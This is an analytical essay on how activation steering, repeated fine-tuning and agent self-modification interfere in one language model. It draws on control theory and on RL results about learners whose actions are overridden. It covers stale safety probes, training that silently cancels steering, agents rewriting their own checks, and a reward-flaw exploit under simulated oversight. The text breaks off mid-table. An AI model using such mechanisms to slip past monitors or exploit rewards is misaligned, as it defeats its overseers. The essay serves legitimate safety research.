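# Interference between training, runtime control and self-modification in one AI system

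## The three processes and four ways they interfere

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Engineers can change its behaviour after release in several ways. Runtime steering adjusts the model's internal calculations while it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on example answers or on people's ratings. Self-modification lets the system change its own memory, tools, code or weights. Most research studies one of these processes at a time, but a company may use all of them in the same week. A change made by one process can then cancel or distort the effects of another, or make the company's detectors give wrong results about the model. Interference is the general term for these effects.

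A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service model that flatters customers. When a customer wrongly insists that the warranty covers a dropped phone, the model agrees, a habit researchers call sycophancy. The shop's engineers steer the model away from flattery at every word it writes, and they attach a probe, a small detector that flags flattering replies. Every Sunday they fine-tune the model on the ratings customers left that week. Between conversations, the model keeps notes on what worked and writes small tools for itself, such as a script that looks up an order. The difficulty is that customers may well give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

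### Weights, activations and steering

Weights are the billions of values that training sets. They stay the same from one customer to the next until somebody trains the model again. Activations are the values that the model computes afresh for each text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) carries a list of some thousands of activations through a stack of layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write each layer as two additions, simplified here by leaving out a rescaling step:

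x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms what each token holds. Each layer adds to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. Anything added at layer 10 can still be there at layer 20, where later layers and any probe will read it.

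Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, so that more of the concept means a longer step along the direction. This hypothesis has known exceptions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models represent as a circle.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave a recipe for finding such a direction that much later work follows. They took multiple-choice questions and ran the model twice on each, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, at one layer, and averaged the differences:

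v = average over questions of [a(question, flattering answer) − a(question, honest answer)]

The question is the same in both runs, so most of what has nothing to do with flattery drops out. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, and the usual name for v is therefore a difference of means. To steer, the engineer picks a multiplier α and adds the vector to the residual stream at each token of the reply:

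h′ = h + αv

This v points towards flattery, so the shop needs a negative α, the same sign convention as in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, about eating only dessert for every meal. With α = 2 the reply praised the idea, and with α = −2 it warned about sugar and fat. Large multipliers degrade the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which steers two more recent models, therefore uses only coefficients that put at most 10% of replies in a "neither" category, a sign of damaged output.

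A different operation removes the direction from the activation. If d is v scaled to length one, then h′ = h − d(d·h) subtracts the activation's entire component along d. Because this operation is linear, an engineer can apply it once to the weights (W′ = W − ddᵀW, for every matrix W that writes to the residual stream). The result is called embedded steering, and it requires no intervention at run time. Glass and colleagues explain that a constant αv can't be folded into the matrices this way because it doesn't depend on the activation.

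### Probes and AUC

A probe takes a reading from the activations and leaves them as they are. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) sets out the usual kind, in that case for predicting whether a model is about to call a tool:

ŷ = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of numbers that the engineer fits to labelled examples, and ŷ lies between 0 and 1. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studies such probes as safety monitors. Duan reads x at the last token of the prompt and freezes w after training, as a company would if it built its monitor once and kept it. In the shop, the monitor raises a flag when ŷ is above some threshold.

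The standard score for such a detector is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random flattering reply gets a higher ŷ than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three flattering replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC does not depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, this probe flags two flattering replies and no honest one. If an update to the model raises every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but one honest reply now scores 0.7, so the shop gets a false alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore examines the ranking and the old threshold's false-alarm rate separately.

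### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers show the model good answers, and training raises the probability of each next token in them. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses and, as Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses negative examples, so training makes some answers more likely and others less likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score r. The standard choice sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), and engineers fit r to best match the choices people made. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights towards higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization*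 (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the model from before training as the reference point.

Training every weight is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

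If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, engineers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Engineers can add BA to W₀ before putting the model into service, without slowing it down, and can subtract BA later if the shop needs to undo a bad Sunday training run.

A model can be trained much more often than weekly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

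### Self-modification

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, propose a working definition for agents, meaning models that act through tools. A self-evolving agent changes itself on the basis of its own experience, the change lasts beyond the task at hand, and at least some of the exploring or learning happens on the agent's own initiative. They write the process as

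Π_next = f(Π, τ, r)

where Π is the whole system, τ the record of what it did on a task, and r the feedback it got. The shop's notes and scripts meet this definition. The Sunday training mostly does not, because engineers choose its data and its schedule, although an agent that retrained its own weights would qualify.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) sort such changes by the part of the system they affect: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, or its workflow (the order in which steps or cooperating agents run). In one of their examples, which could come from the shop, a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback, and the agent begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The weights stay the same, but the notes in memory enter the text that the model reads and so alter its activations. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a more far-reaching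 arrangement, in which one agent reads the records of past runs and revises the conditions under which other agents work, including validators and permission rules, so the system can rewrite some of the checks on itself.

### Feedback loops and fixed settings

In control engineering, a loop repeatedly measures a system and changes it in response. A thermostat is part of a loop, but a boiler on a timer is not, because it burns for the same hour whether the house is cold or hot. The shop's devices differ in whether they are part of a loop.

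| Device in the shop | What it measures | What it changes | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering vector | Nothing while it runs | Activations | Every token |
| Probe | Activations | Nothing, unless somebody or something acts on the flag | Every reply |
| Preference fine-tuning | Customers' ratings | Weights | Every week |
| Self-modification | Outcomes of past conversations | Memory and tools | After each conversation |

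Like the boiler on a timer, the constant steering vector does not respond to current conditions. Engineers measured activations when they built v, and the model has since received the same push whether it was about to flatter or was already being blunt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that this method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α may not fully determine the result. If Sunday's training makes the model more flattering, α stays the same, because the method does not measure the vector's effect and so cannot correct for the change.

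Nguyen and colleagues show that ordinary steering has the form of proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error. Their account differs from the one here mostly in what counts as time. Their time steps are the layers of the model, and their error is the gap between average activations on two datasets. An engineer computes this gap beforehand, without using any information about the current customer or next week's weights. Removing a direction by projection is a mixed case, because the amount removed depends on the current activation but not on the resulting reply.

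Steering can be a real loop. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, recomputes the strength of steering at each time step t from the error e, the gap between desired and actual behaviour:

α_t = K_P·e_t + K_I·(sum of all errors so far) + K_D·(e_t − e_(t−1))

The K's are constants. The sum makes the correction grow while an error persists, and the last term reacts to sudden changes. A cruder method starts steering only when a monitor's score passes a threshold. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) includes both this kind of steering and steering that is always on. The shop could use its probe as the monitor, but then an inaccurate probe would also make the steering badly timed.

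The shop's processes run on time scales from a fraction of a second to a week. Control engineers have a theory of when such differences keep control loops from disturbing each other.

### Override, compensation, stale monitors and cross-coupling

Steering and training can interfere because both change activations in the residual stream. If training changes a weight matrix by δW, the matrix's output for an input h changes by δW·h. A steering vector also adds a term to an activation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between the two, which holds for small changes. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, by Adila and Cooper, gives the limiting case, in which adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations to those of the original makes it behave like the fine-tuned model. Training can therefore act as a steering vector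 or cancel one that is already there.

*Override* occurs when a later change cancels the effect of an earlier one. In March, the shop starts using a steering vector to reduce flattery. Customers reward agreement, so by May the weekly training has raised flattery by as much as the vector lowers it. The replies are then as flattering as they were before steering began, even though the vector's setting hasn't changed.

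*Compensation* arises when training takes place with a control switched on and produces weights that offset it. Suppose the vector makes replies a little curt as well as more honest, and customers rate curt replies lower. Training on steered replies then shifts the weights towards warmth by roughly enough to cancel the curtness, so the tone is about right while the vector is on. If an engineer removes the vector, perhaps to simplify the software, the replies become more effusive than they were before the shop began steering and training the model. Unlike override, which shows while the control is running, compensation can stay hidden until somebody turns the control off. Some researchers use the same mechanism deliberately by steering a model during fine-tuning.

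A *stale monitor* has lost accuracy because the model it reads has changed. The shop fitted its probe in January, and after ten Sundays the model may represent flattery along a somewhat different direction in its activations, while w still points along the old one. An engineer can recover the information with a new probe if it has only moved, which is called drift, but not if training has erased it.

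Steering can also disrupt a probe without changing the weights. For a probe that reads the steered layer, w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v), so every reply's score shifts by the same amount before σ is applied. The replies keep their ranking, but the old threshold becomes wrong, as in the worked example above. The probe may then flag fewer replies even if they are no more honest.

*Cross-coupling* means that a change aimed at one behaviour also changes another. A steering vector that points away from flattery may also point partly away from agreement in general, in which case the model starts to dispute valid warranty claims. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* that their own steering may have this effect. They ran no control test on agreement with true statements, so any fall in sycophancy could partly reflect a general tendency to disagree. In the shop,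 annoyed customers would then leave low ratings, and the next Sunday's training would respond to a problem that the steering created.

### Which pairs researchers have tested

Experiments rarely run more than two of these processes together, so a finding about one pair may not apply to another. Most of these experiments include fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues embed steering in the weights and then fine-tune, using supervised learning in some runs and RLHF in others. Panickssery and colleagues steer a model after fine-tuning it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trains weight changes and activation changes jointly.

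Duan keeps monitoring probes frozen while the model undergoes LoRA updates and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests another probe design under similar updates, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also examines the fixed threshold. Other researchers have trained models directly against a monitor.

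Self-modification has had less of this kind of testing. Shao and colleagues test it against a model's existing safety training. Sharma and colleagues combine runtime steering with five ways of handling stored memories. Unlike in the shop, those memories come from a benchmark and the model never rewrites them, so the study tests steering with memory filtering rather than with self-modification. None of these works steers a model that edits its own notes and tools, follows a frozen probe through a long run of such edits, or combines steering, repeated retraining and self-modification in one system.

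## What control engineering says about loops that act on one system

A large factory can have thousands of control loops, each with a sensor, a controller and something to adjust, such as a valve. According to *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on coupled loops, engineers can usually design the loops one at a time because most of them barely affect one another. Boilers, paper machines and distillation columns are exceptions. For such systems, engineers have worked out how far apart the speeds of two loops should be and how to recognise loops that will interfere at any speed.

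### Cascade control and the factor of five

In cascade control, one controller's output is another controller's input, usually its target. Franks and Worley's *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control* describes a chemical reactor with a steam-heated jacket. The outer controller measures the product's temperature and sets a target temperature for the jacket. The inner controller measures the jacket's temperature and adjusts the steam valve to meet that target. If the steam supply weakens, the inner controller can restore the jacket's temperature before the product has cooled much.

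Franks and Worley simulated systems of this kind on an analogue computer in 1956 and compared them with a single controller. They added up the error over time, giving more weight to errors that lasted. For the reactor, with main lags of 3.2 minutes in the jacket and 10 minutes in the product, they estimated that cascade control would reduce the error 400-fold after a change in the steam supply, but only 3.6-fold after a change in the desired temperature. The advantage disappeared when the part of the process outside the inner loop had no lag, because the outer controller then only duplicated the inner one.

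In *Five Rules*, McMillan advises engineers to make the inner loop respond at least five times faster than the outer one. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give about the same figure in their textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*. They write that once the inner loop's response time is below roughly a fifth of the outer loop's, its exact value no longer affects the outer loop.

A simplified model shows where a figure of this size comes from. Suppose both loops measure the same temperature x. The inner loop moves x towards a target r, and the outer loop moves r until x reaches the final target s:

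dx/dt = a(r − x)

dr/dt = b(s − x)

The constant a is the speed of the inner loop. If the inner loop were instantaneous, x would equal r and the outer loop would close its own gap at speed b, so a/b measures how many times faster the inner loop is. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the equation for r gives

d²x/dt² + a·dx/dt + ab·x = ab·s

A weight on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. The behaviour of both systems depends on the damping ratio ζ, which for the weight is the ratio of the friction to the least friction that prevents overshoot. Here ζ = a/(2√(ab)) = ½√(a/b). When ζ is 1 or more, x approaches s without passing it. When ζ is below 1, x overshoots s by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the change in target.

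| Inner speed ÷ outer speed (a/b) | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | None |
| 4 | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 60% |

In this model the threshold is four, and a factor of five leaves a little room for error. The overshoot occurs because the outer loop keeps raising r before x has fully responded to earlier increases. By the time x reaches s, r is already above s, so x keeps rising.

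With only these two lags, the oscillations always die out. Real systems have more lags, and then they may not. Suppose the outer controller reads the temperature through a slow sensor, whose reading y follows x at speed c:

dy/dt = c(x − y)

dr/dt = b(s − y)

Solutions that grow or shrink as e^(zt) must now satisfy z³ + (a + c)z² + ac·z + abc = 0. Routh's test, a standard check for such equations, shows that all the solutions shrink only if (a + c)·ac is greater than abc, which simplifies to b < a + c. If a and c are both 1 per minute, an outer speed b of 0.2 per minute is safe, but a speed of 2.5 produces oscillations that grow until something breaks or reaches its limit.

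### When one loop reverses another

In a cascade, an engineer connects the loops on purpose. Other loops affect each other because they share a process. In a lecture at Lund University, Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, analyse a process with two inputs, u₁ and u₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. After any change has settled,

y₁ = u₁ + 2u₂

y₂ = u₁ + u₂

Loop 1 adjusts u₁ to control y₁. Loop 2 adjusts u₂ to hold y₂ near zero, using the rule u₂ = −k·y₂, where k is its strength. With loop 2 switched off, raising u₁ by one unit raises y₁ by one unit. With loop 2 on, the same change makes y₂ rise, loop 2 lowers u₂ in response, and the lower u₂ pulls y₁ down. Substituting gives y₂ = u₁/(1 + k) and then

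y₁ = u₁ · (1 − k)/(1 + k)

The factor (1 − k)/(1 + k) is loop 1's static gain, the lasting effect of its input on its output. It is 1 when k = 0, about 0.11 when k = 0.8 and about −0.23 when k = 1.6. In the lecture's simulations, loop 1 works well without loop 2 and becomes sluggish at k = 0.8. At k = 1.6, its controller raises u₁ to increase y₁, but y₁ falls.

The same equations, with invented numbers, could describe the online shop. Let u₁ be the warmth that training puts into the model, u₂ the amount of steering towards flattery, y₁ the customers' ratings and y₂ the level of flattery. The engineers install a controller that adjusts the steering to hold flattery constant. When training adds one unit of warmth, flattery starts to rise, and the controller removes one unit of steering. Ratings gain one point from the added warmth and lose two from the reduced steering, so they fall by one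 point, even though the same training method raised them in every test without the controller.

Edgar Bristol, a control engineer, proposed a measure of this effect in 1966. The relative gain λ is the static gain of a loop with the other loop off, divided by its gain when the other loop holds its output perfectly. For two loops,

λ = p₁₁p₂₂/(p₁₁p₂₂ − p₁₂p₂₁)

where p₁₂ is the lasting effect of input 2 on output 1, and so on. In the lecture's example λ = 1/(1 − 2) = −1. A value of 1 means that the other loop makes no difference to the static gain. Between 0 and 1 the other loop strengthens the gain, above 1 it weakens it, and below 0 it reverses it. Bernhardsson and Åström solve the problem by exchanging the inputs, so that u₂ controls y₁ and u₁ controls y₂. The relative gain is then 2, and loop 1's static gain falls from 2 towards 1 as the other loop gets stronger but never changes sign.

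Slowing loop 1 down would not have solved the problem. A slow loop responds to the system's behavior after everything else has settled, and in this example the gain is reversed by then. If loop 1 has integral action, meaning that it keeps adjusting as long as any error remains, it is unstable for every k above 1, however slowly it adjusts.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite present a theorem about stable processes in which every loop has integral action. If one loop has a negative relative gain, at least one of three faults must exist: the complete system is unstable, that loop is unstable when it runs alone, or the complete system becomes unstable when that loop stops working. A system with only the last fault can pass every test run with all its loops working. The fault can appear even if nobody switches a loop off. For example, a valve that is already fully open can't open further, so its loop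 has in effect stopped. Steering a model has a comparable limit, because large multipliers damage the text.

A relative gain of 1 does not guarantee safety, because it describes only the settled state. *Interaction* gives an example with that value in which two loops together control a process quickly, but the process becomes unstable if either loop fails. A fivefold difference in speed between loops is also not always enough to prevent oscillation. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give an example in which the relative gain (λ) is 0.17, so interaction makes each loop about six times stronger than its designer intended. With response times of 5 and 1, the outputs oscillated, and the oscillation disappeared only when one loop was about 22 times slower than the other.

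### Two controllers for one quantity

Sometimes two controllers have the same job. In a lecture, Bernhardsson and Åström discuss two motors that turn one shaft. The speed depends on the sum of their torques, so if one motor adds torque and the other removes the same amount, the speed does not change and neither controller corrects the imbalance. When both controllers have integral action, nothing determines how the motors share the load. In their simulation, one motor ends up braking while the other drives. They recommend giving integral action to only one controller.

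Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a method called input resetting that avoids this problem. A fast input deals with sudden changes, and a slower controller gradually adjusts a second input until the fast one can return to its resting value. Steering and training could share a task in the same way. Engineers would steer the model as soon as they noticed a problem, then train it on the same goal and reduce the steering multiplier as the training took effect. This depends on both processes having the same target. The shop's processes do not, because its engineers want less flattery and its customers reward more of it.

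### Fast and slow variables in learning algorithms

The cascade model assumed smooth changes and perfect measurements. Learning algorithms change in steps and work from noisy data. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of such algorithms that run together at different speeds. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the result for a fast variable x and a slow variable y:

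x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)·[h(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n)·[g(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

The functions h and g give the average direction of each update, and a(n) and b(n) are the step sizes. Both step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, which lets the variables travel any distance. They must also shrink quickly enough that the sums of their squares are finite, so that the noise averages out. The ratio b(n)/a(n) must also go to zero. For example, a(n) = 1/n^0.6 and b(n) = 1/n meet these requirements.

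The theorem has two further conditions, apart from technical ones such as the variables staying bounded. First, with y held fixed, x must settle at a single stable point, λ(y). (This λ is a function, unrelated to Bristol's relative gain.) Second, if x were always at λ(y), y would have to settle at a single stable value, y*, wherever it started. Under these conditions, (x, y) converges to (λ(y*), y*) with probability 1. In the cascade model, λ(r) = r because the inner loop brings x to its target, r. The outer equation becomes dr/dt = b(s − r), so r approaches s without overshoot.

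The fast variable has to settle again each time the slow one moves. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) describes this process using a curve made up of the fast variable's resting points, one for each value of the slow variable. After a brief initial adjustment, the two variables stay near this curve as the slow one moves.

Actor-critic algorithms apply timescale separation to reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how well the current policy performs, and the actor uses those estimates to improve the policy. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (1997) treats the critic as the fast variable and the actor as the slow one. The critic keeps learning, so its estimates can follow each change in the policy. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement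 Learning* (2026) proves that a fast variable tracks a slow one in this way. The proof divides time into short periods. During each period, the fast variable comes close to its current resting point, and the slow variable changes too little to move that point far.

Borkar's 2024 paper covers cases where the fast variable has no single resting point. The simplest example is gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, on a function with several valleys. The slow variable then depends on which valley the fast one is in. Borkar describes a set of paths the slow variable may follow in the long run, but has no general rule for choosing among them.

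### Why adaptive controllers became unstable

An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs. By 1980 several groups had proved their adaptive controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that the engineer knew how complex the controlled system could be. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that real systems always break this assumption. Every machine has some fast behaviour, called unmodelled dynamics, that the engineer's model leaves out.

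Their main test case was a system that the controller treated as a single lag, although it also had a faster component. The controller had two settings, k_r for the target signal and k_y for the measured output. It changed each setting at a rate proportional to the corresponding signal multiplied by the error. Suppose a disturbance puts the same oscillation into both:

signal = B + C·sin(ωt)

error = A·sin(ωt + φ)

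The oscillation in the error averages to zero, but the product of signal and error averages ½AC·cos φ, which usually isn't zero. The controller adds up this product over time, so the setting drifts by about ½AC·cos φ·t for as long as the disturbance continues.

In one simulation the target was a constant 2 and the disturbance was 0.5·sin(8t). The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but k_y drifted for hundreds of seconds until the controller became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delayed the instability, because the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the system failed faster, within 20 seconds, when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the test system responded half a cycle late, so corrections reinforced the error. A target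 that oscillated at 8 radians per second did not cause this failure.

In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström gave another explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine one setting, but this controller was adjusting two. Many combinations of k_r and k_y produce the same steady output, so the settings can drift without any visible change until they reach values at which the unmodelled dynamics matter. Åström suggested varying the target slowly and strongly enough to determine both settings, or switching adaptation off when the data carry too little information. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that variation could help, but warned that it might protect against only very small disturbances. They also recommended a known, stable backup controller. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later offered a solution in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive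 Control* for linear systems whose internal state engineers can measure. Their algorithm keeps the adapted settings within fixed bounds.

### How far the analogy extends to language models

Steering and training seem to satisfy the rule of five easily. A model that writes 50 tokens a second applies its steering vector every 20 milliseconds. A week between releases is about 30 million times longer than that, and even a five-hour interval like Cursor's is 900,000 times longer.

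These ratios compare the wrong speeds. The inner loop of a cascade counts as fast because it corrects its own error quickly. A constant vector corrects no error, however often the model applies it, so correction happens only when engineers compute a new vector. If they do this once a month and train the model every week, the vector is updated only about a quarter as often as the model is trained, even though it was meant to be the faster process.

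Borkar's theorem leads to the same conclusion. Let y be the model's weights, x the steering vector or the probe's weights, and λ(y) the best vector or probe for the current model. The theorem requires x to move towards λ(y) after each change in y. A frozen vector or probe has an update h of zero, so x stays at λ(y₀), the best choice for the model as it was when engineers built the vector or probe. The gap between λ(y) and λ(y₀) then depends entirely on how far training has moved the model. Refitting x after each training update would let it follow λ(y), much as a critic follows its actor. Borkar does not discuss steering or probes, so this application of the theorem is an inference.

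Someone could object that the activations do settle again, since the model computes them afresh from the current weights for every token. This is true, and if x stands for the steered activations, the theorem may well apply. But it would then describe where training ends up, which may not be where the engineers want it. Suppose the level of flattery is f = y − α, where y now stands for the flattery that the weights alone would produce and α for what steering removes. Training moves y until flattery reaches p, the level that customers reward most:

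dy/dt = b(p − f)

This stops when f = p, so y = p + α. Training has then cancelled the steering completely, and if an engineer removes the vector, flattery jumps to p + α. The same equation therefore produces both override and compensation, even when steering and training act at very different speeds. Real training may stop well short of this point, depending on the strength of the reward and the length of training.

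Giving the steering its own feedback leads to a different problem. Suppose a controller with integral action adjusts the steering u to bring flattery down to q, so that f = y + u and

du/dt = a(q − f)

With q = 0, p = 6, a = 5 and b = 1, flattery soon settles at 1, close to the engineers' target. But y then rises by 5 and u falls by 5 in each unit of time. The replies look stable while the weights become more flattering and the steering gets stronger to offset them. Once the steering reaches the largest multiplier that can be used without spoiling the text, it cannot get any stronger, and flattery climbs to the customers' level of 6. Anyone who runs feedback steering on a model in training should record the multiplier, because it gives warning of this rise and the replies do not.

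Nguyen and colleagues apply control theory to steering. They prove that ordinary steering, which is a form of proportional control, leaves a lasting error when something keeps disturbing the activations. In tests on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, part of the original error remained through the later layers. Adding an integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, which a derivative term reduced.

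Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that even with the added terms this method is effectively open-loop, meaning that it runs without feedback. Their own method measures the activation z at each layer during the reply and adds

u = (β* − v·z)·K·v

Here v is the direction of the behaviour, β* is the desired strength and K is a matrix that accounts for the effect on later layers. If training made the model more flattering along v, then v·z would change and the correction would change with it. But Skifstad and colleagues design the controller for fixed weights and obtain v, β* and K from the model with those weights. If training rotated the direction that represents flattery, the controller would keep measuring and correcting along the old direction. This, too, is an inference, because they did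 not retrain the model in their experiments.

*Out of Control* (2025) comes closer to the problem of several processes in one system. It proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" that divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, each with its own controllers. It treats coupling between the layers as unavoidable, because a change at a low layer can shift parameters or representations that higher layers depend on. Each controller should therefore give the layer above it a well-understood set of variables, which a frozen probe on a model that is still changing does not do.

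This mathematics applies only partly to language models. In Borkar's analysis, step sizes shrink towards zero, but they don't when a company keeps retraining every week on new ratings. Training a neural network can also end at many different points, which is the harder case in Borkar's 2024 paper. Relative gains assume that effects are proportional to their causes, so they could describe a model only near its current weights.

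Even so, an engineer could estimate a relative gain for the shop by measuring how a small amount of training and a small change in steering each affect ratings and flattery. Researchers have already measured some side effects of steering. If the relative gain were negative, switching on one process could reverse the effect of the other. The shop would have to repeat the measurements as the model changed.

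The work on adaptive control suggests a slower danger. Training uses one signal, customers' ratings, to adjust billions of weights. Many different sets of weights could earn the same ratings, so the weights could drift while the ratings stayed the same, much as k_y drifted while the output stayed steady. Such drift would affect a probe that reads the activations. The reference copy in methods such as DPO acts somewhat like a bound. But if each Sunday's training uses the previous Sunday's model as its reference, the bound moves with the model and does not limit the total drift.

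## What reinforcement learning theory says about a learner whose actions are overridden

The equations for flattery under steering assumed that training responds to the replies customers receive, including the effect of steering. Some learning algorithms work this way, but others learn as if the control did not exist. Suppose the online shop installs a filter that catches 90% of the unauthorised refund promises the model writes and sends a standard apology instead. Customers rate a refund promise 3, a correct explanation of the warranty 2 and the apology 0. A proposed refund promise therefore gets an average rating of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. An algorithm that scores each proposed reply by the rating that followed learns to explain the warranty. An algorithm that scores a reply only by the ratings it got when customers received it learns that refund promises are worth 3, and keeps proposing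 them. If the engineers later remove the filter, the model trained with the first algorithm still explains the warranty, whereas the model trained with the second promises refunds to everyone.

### Decision processes with modified actions

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment gives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

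This definition assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop the assumption. In their modified-action process, the executed action follows

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability of action a given the whole policy π and the current state s. An ordinary decision process is the special case in which P_A equals π(a | s). They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. If the shop's model proposes a refund in half its replies, the virtual policy's probability of a refund is 50% and the empirical policy's is 5%.

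P_A can depend on anything about the policy, so the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it proceed, a robot with a damaged motor, and errors from storing weights at lower precision. The policy still picks its action from the state alone, without information about whether an override will follow, so any response to the override must come from training. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the causal diagram of the process to make this missing information explicit.

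### Four objectives and what they converge to

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. They repeatedly move the estimate towards

R(s, a) + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action, and they prefer whichever action has the highest Q. Algorithms differ in how they choose a′. In an ordinary decision process they all aim at the same optimal policy, but Langlois and Everitt prove that their aims diverge once something modifies the actions.

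Q-learning uses the Bellman optimality objective, which takes a′ to be the action with the highest Q in the new state. P_A does not appear in this objective's equation, so the solution is the best policy for the same environment without overrides. The virtual policy value objective samples a′ from π itself. Its equation also omits P_A, so it has the same solution.

The empirical policy value objective uses the action that the environment executed. Later overrides therefore lower the value of the states where they happen, and the learner avoids those states. But Q(s, a) is still the value of executing a, so the learner picks its present action as if it could not be overridden. This objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment where one action looks best until the policy chooses it with certainty, which triggers the override and makes a different action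 look better.

Direct reward maximisation tries out complete policies and keeps those that earn more reward, without using Q. The rewards come from executed actions, so the resulting policy reflects the effects of every override, present and future.

| Objective | Algorithm | Next action a′ | Accounts for later overrides? | Accounts for the present one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Highest-valued action | No | No |
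| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Sample from π | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Executed action | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None | Yes | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to their solutions, and that Empirical Sarsa does so whenever it has one. They assume that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, much as in Borkar's theorem, and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

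### An experiment with simulated oversight

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time the environment gives it the opposite. The reward function has a flaw that the learner can exploit. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Aborting earns -3. Before any real task, a supervisor simulates the policy and forces an abort if the policy exploits the flaw there.

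Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
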